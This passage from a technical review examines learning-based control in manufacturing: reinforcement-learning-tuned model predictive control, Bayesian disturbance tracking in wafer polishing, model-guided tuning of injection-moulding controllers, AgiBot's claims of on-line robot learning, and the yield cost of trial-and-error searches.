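Cronrath's most promising result combines learning with model predictive control. In a simulated station where a robot collects parts into kits, the controller plans the robot's movements with a model, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$:

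$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tau\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad \tau = r + \gamma V_\theta(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)$$

$Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the return that the controller's plan predicts if it starts with action $a$, and $V_\theta(s')$ is the return it predicts from the next state. The difference $\tau$ is positive when the step went better than the plan predicted. This update adjusts the parameters using the returns that matter for control, whereas system identification would choose the parameters that best predict the robot's movements. The learned parameters differed slightly from the true ones, but energy use was almost as low as with the true values, and the robot met its deadlines.

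### Tracking a disturbance from wafer to wafer

Some production errors are mainly a shift that changes slowly from one run to the next. In chemical mechanical planarization, a machine polishes excess material off a silicon wafer, and ageing equipment gradually changes the result. Li, Du and Jiang (2023), in *MFRL-BI*, describe the outcome of run $t$ as

$$y_t = g(u_t) + d_t$$

where $g$ is the unknown effect of the recipe $u_t$ and $d_t$ is a disturbance that no sensor measures. Their controller searches for a good recipe by trial changes much like those of SPSA, and updates its estimate of the disturbance by Bayesian inference after each run.

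In the simplest case, the controller expects a disturbance of $\mu$ with variance $s^2$, and the latest wafer suggests a value $\hat d$ with error variance $v$. The new estimate is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v}\,(\hat d - \mu)$$

If $\mu = 0$, $s^2 = 4$, $v = 1$ and the shift measured on the wafer is 5 nanometres, the new estimate is 4 nanometres. The next recipe compensates for 4 nanometres rather than 5 because part of the measured shift may be noise.

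The method assumes that the disturbance shifts the result by the same amount for every recipe. Suppose a machine should remove 10 nanometres per second, but wear has reduced this to 9. With a target of 100 nanometres, the controller settles on an estimated shift of about −11 nanometres and hits the target. If the next product needs only 50 nanometres, the same correction makes the machine remove 55, which is 5 too many. Without any correction it would have removed 45, which is 5 too few. A model of the worn polishing rate would have been accurate for both products.

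Li and colleagues report that their controller performed well in numerical studies when the process model was unknown. The method is described as "model-free", but its initial search uses extensive data from virtual metrology, which predicts wafer quality with a model instead of measuring it. Errors in those predictions could therefore affect the recipes.

### Twenty cycles of injection moulding

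*Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding* (Ahlers, Göllinger et al., 2026) tunes a simple feedback controller instead of training a neural policy. The controller regulates the pressure in the mould, and an operator can inspect its behaviour as a curve. The method updates the controller's 1 to 30 numerical settings after each moulding cycle, while the plastic cools.

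The method starts with a process model fitted to recent cycles. The model simulates a cycle with each candidate controller and predicts its cost, which rises with pressure errors and abrupt machine movements. A second statistical model, a Gaussian process, learns how far these predicted costs differ from the measured ones. The total is

$$J_{\text{total}}(\theta) = J_M(\theta) + \tilde J(\theta)$$

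where $J_M$ is the simulated cost and $\tilde J$ is the correction. The correction applies to the cost of a whole cycle, so it can absorb errors in the process model without locating them.

The method next tries the controller that minimises the expected cost plus $\kappa$ times its standard deviation. Suppose controller A has an expected cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and B has an expected cost of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. With $\kappa = 1$, the scores are 11 and 12, so the method tries A. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often subtracts the standard deviation term to encourage exploration, and would then try B. The method also searches only within a region around the best controller so far, and this region grows after a success and shrinks after a failure.

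In simulation, the method took no more than 20 cycles to find controllers at least as good as those from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, with fewer trials that performed very badly. The simulated plant used different equations from the process model, so the test was not circular, but it lacked the unexpected problems of a real machine, such as a dirty pressure sensor. The search is also cautious, so it can be expected to find good controllers only near its starting point.

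*Guided Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Data-driven Controller Tuning with Digital Twins* (Nobar, Keller and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines a corrected digital twin with real measurements, and accounts for the cost of each kind of trial.

### AgiBot's pilot line

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot says its robots learn on the factory floor. *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports the company's account of a pilot line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer Technology. According to AgiBot, the robots learn new skills within tens of minutes, maintain their performance, and need only small hardware changes when the product changes. The company calls this the first use of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics.

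If the account is accurate, training on the line is practical for at least some handling tasks, and the simulator's errors matter much less for those tasks. But the report includes no success rates, scrap counts or comparison with a conventionally programmed robot. It also doesn't include how much the robots had learned before they reached the line, and that earlier learning could account for most of the speed.

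AgiBot has since found a larger customer, Lens Technology. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) describes the companies' plan to put dozens of robots on smartphone testing lines, where they will load and unload test stations. A successful deployment would show that the robots are useful, but not that they learned on the line, because they could do this work without learning there.

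### What do the trials cost?

Whether learning on the line is worthwhile depends heavily on how fast the line produces parts. Suppose a search takes 100 trials that lose an average of 5 points of yield each, and then improves the yield by 0.5 points. The factory must then make 1,000 parts or batches to recover the loss. That takes under three hours on a press that makes a part every ten seconds, but 2.7 years in a reactor that finishes one batch a day.

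The search has to be repeated because the best temperature drifts. In the earlier example, where wear moves it by 0.1 degrees a week, each part loses $0.0005w^2$ points $w$ weeks after the last search. Balancing this loss against the points lost during a new search gives an interval of about three weeks for the press and 60 weeks for the reactor. Each search would take 17 minutes on the press but more than three months on the reactor, and the reactor's best temperature would move by another 1.4 degrees in that time. For slow processes, a method that needs ten trials instead of 100 may be the only one worth using.

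These calculations count only lost yield as the harm from a bad trial. If a trial can crack a die or start a fire, engineers have to exclude it in advance, however much the agent might learn from it. Widening the permitted range step by step, as in a live trial, is reasonable where damage builds up gradually and sensors can detect it, but not where a tool can break without warning.

### When is a simpler method the better choice?

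Direct optimisation is usually the better starting point for a few set-points on a stable process. It needs no simulator, and an engineer can see every change it makes. If a rough model exists and the plant settles between changes, modifier adaptation can use the model to take better steps. Neither method helps much when each part needs different settings, because the search would have to restart for every part.

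Model predictive control suits processes in which actions have delayed effects and the plant must stay within known limits. It can handle a new target or a tighter limit at the next control step, whereas a trained policy may need retraining. It also depends on a model, but engineers can update that model without training a new policy. Its main drawback is that it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long with a detailed model.

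Cronrath concludes that model predictive control with learned parameters may be the right tool for many automation tasks. This conclusion is based on a handful of case studies in the thesis, mostly simulated, and Cronrath calls for a comparison on a representative set of problems.

The case for a reinforcement-learning policy is strongest when conditions vary too much for a fixed setting, decisions have long-term effects, and planning at every step is too slow or has already failed. The distillation column in Yokkaichi partly fit this description, because conventional controllers had failed to balance its two goals. The case is weaker for a press that makes the same part all year, where an engineer would probably learn more from 20 careful trials than from another million steps in the surrogate model.
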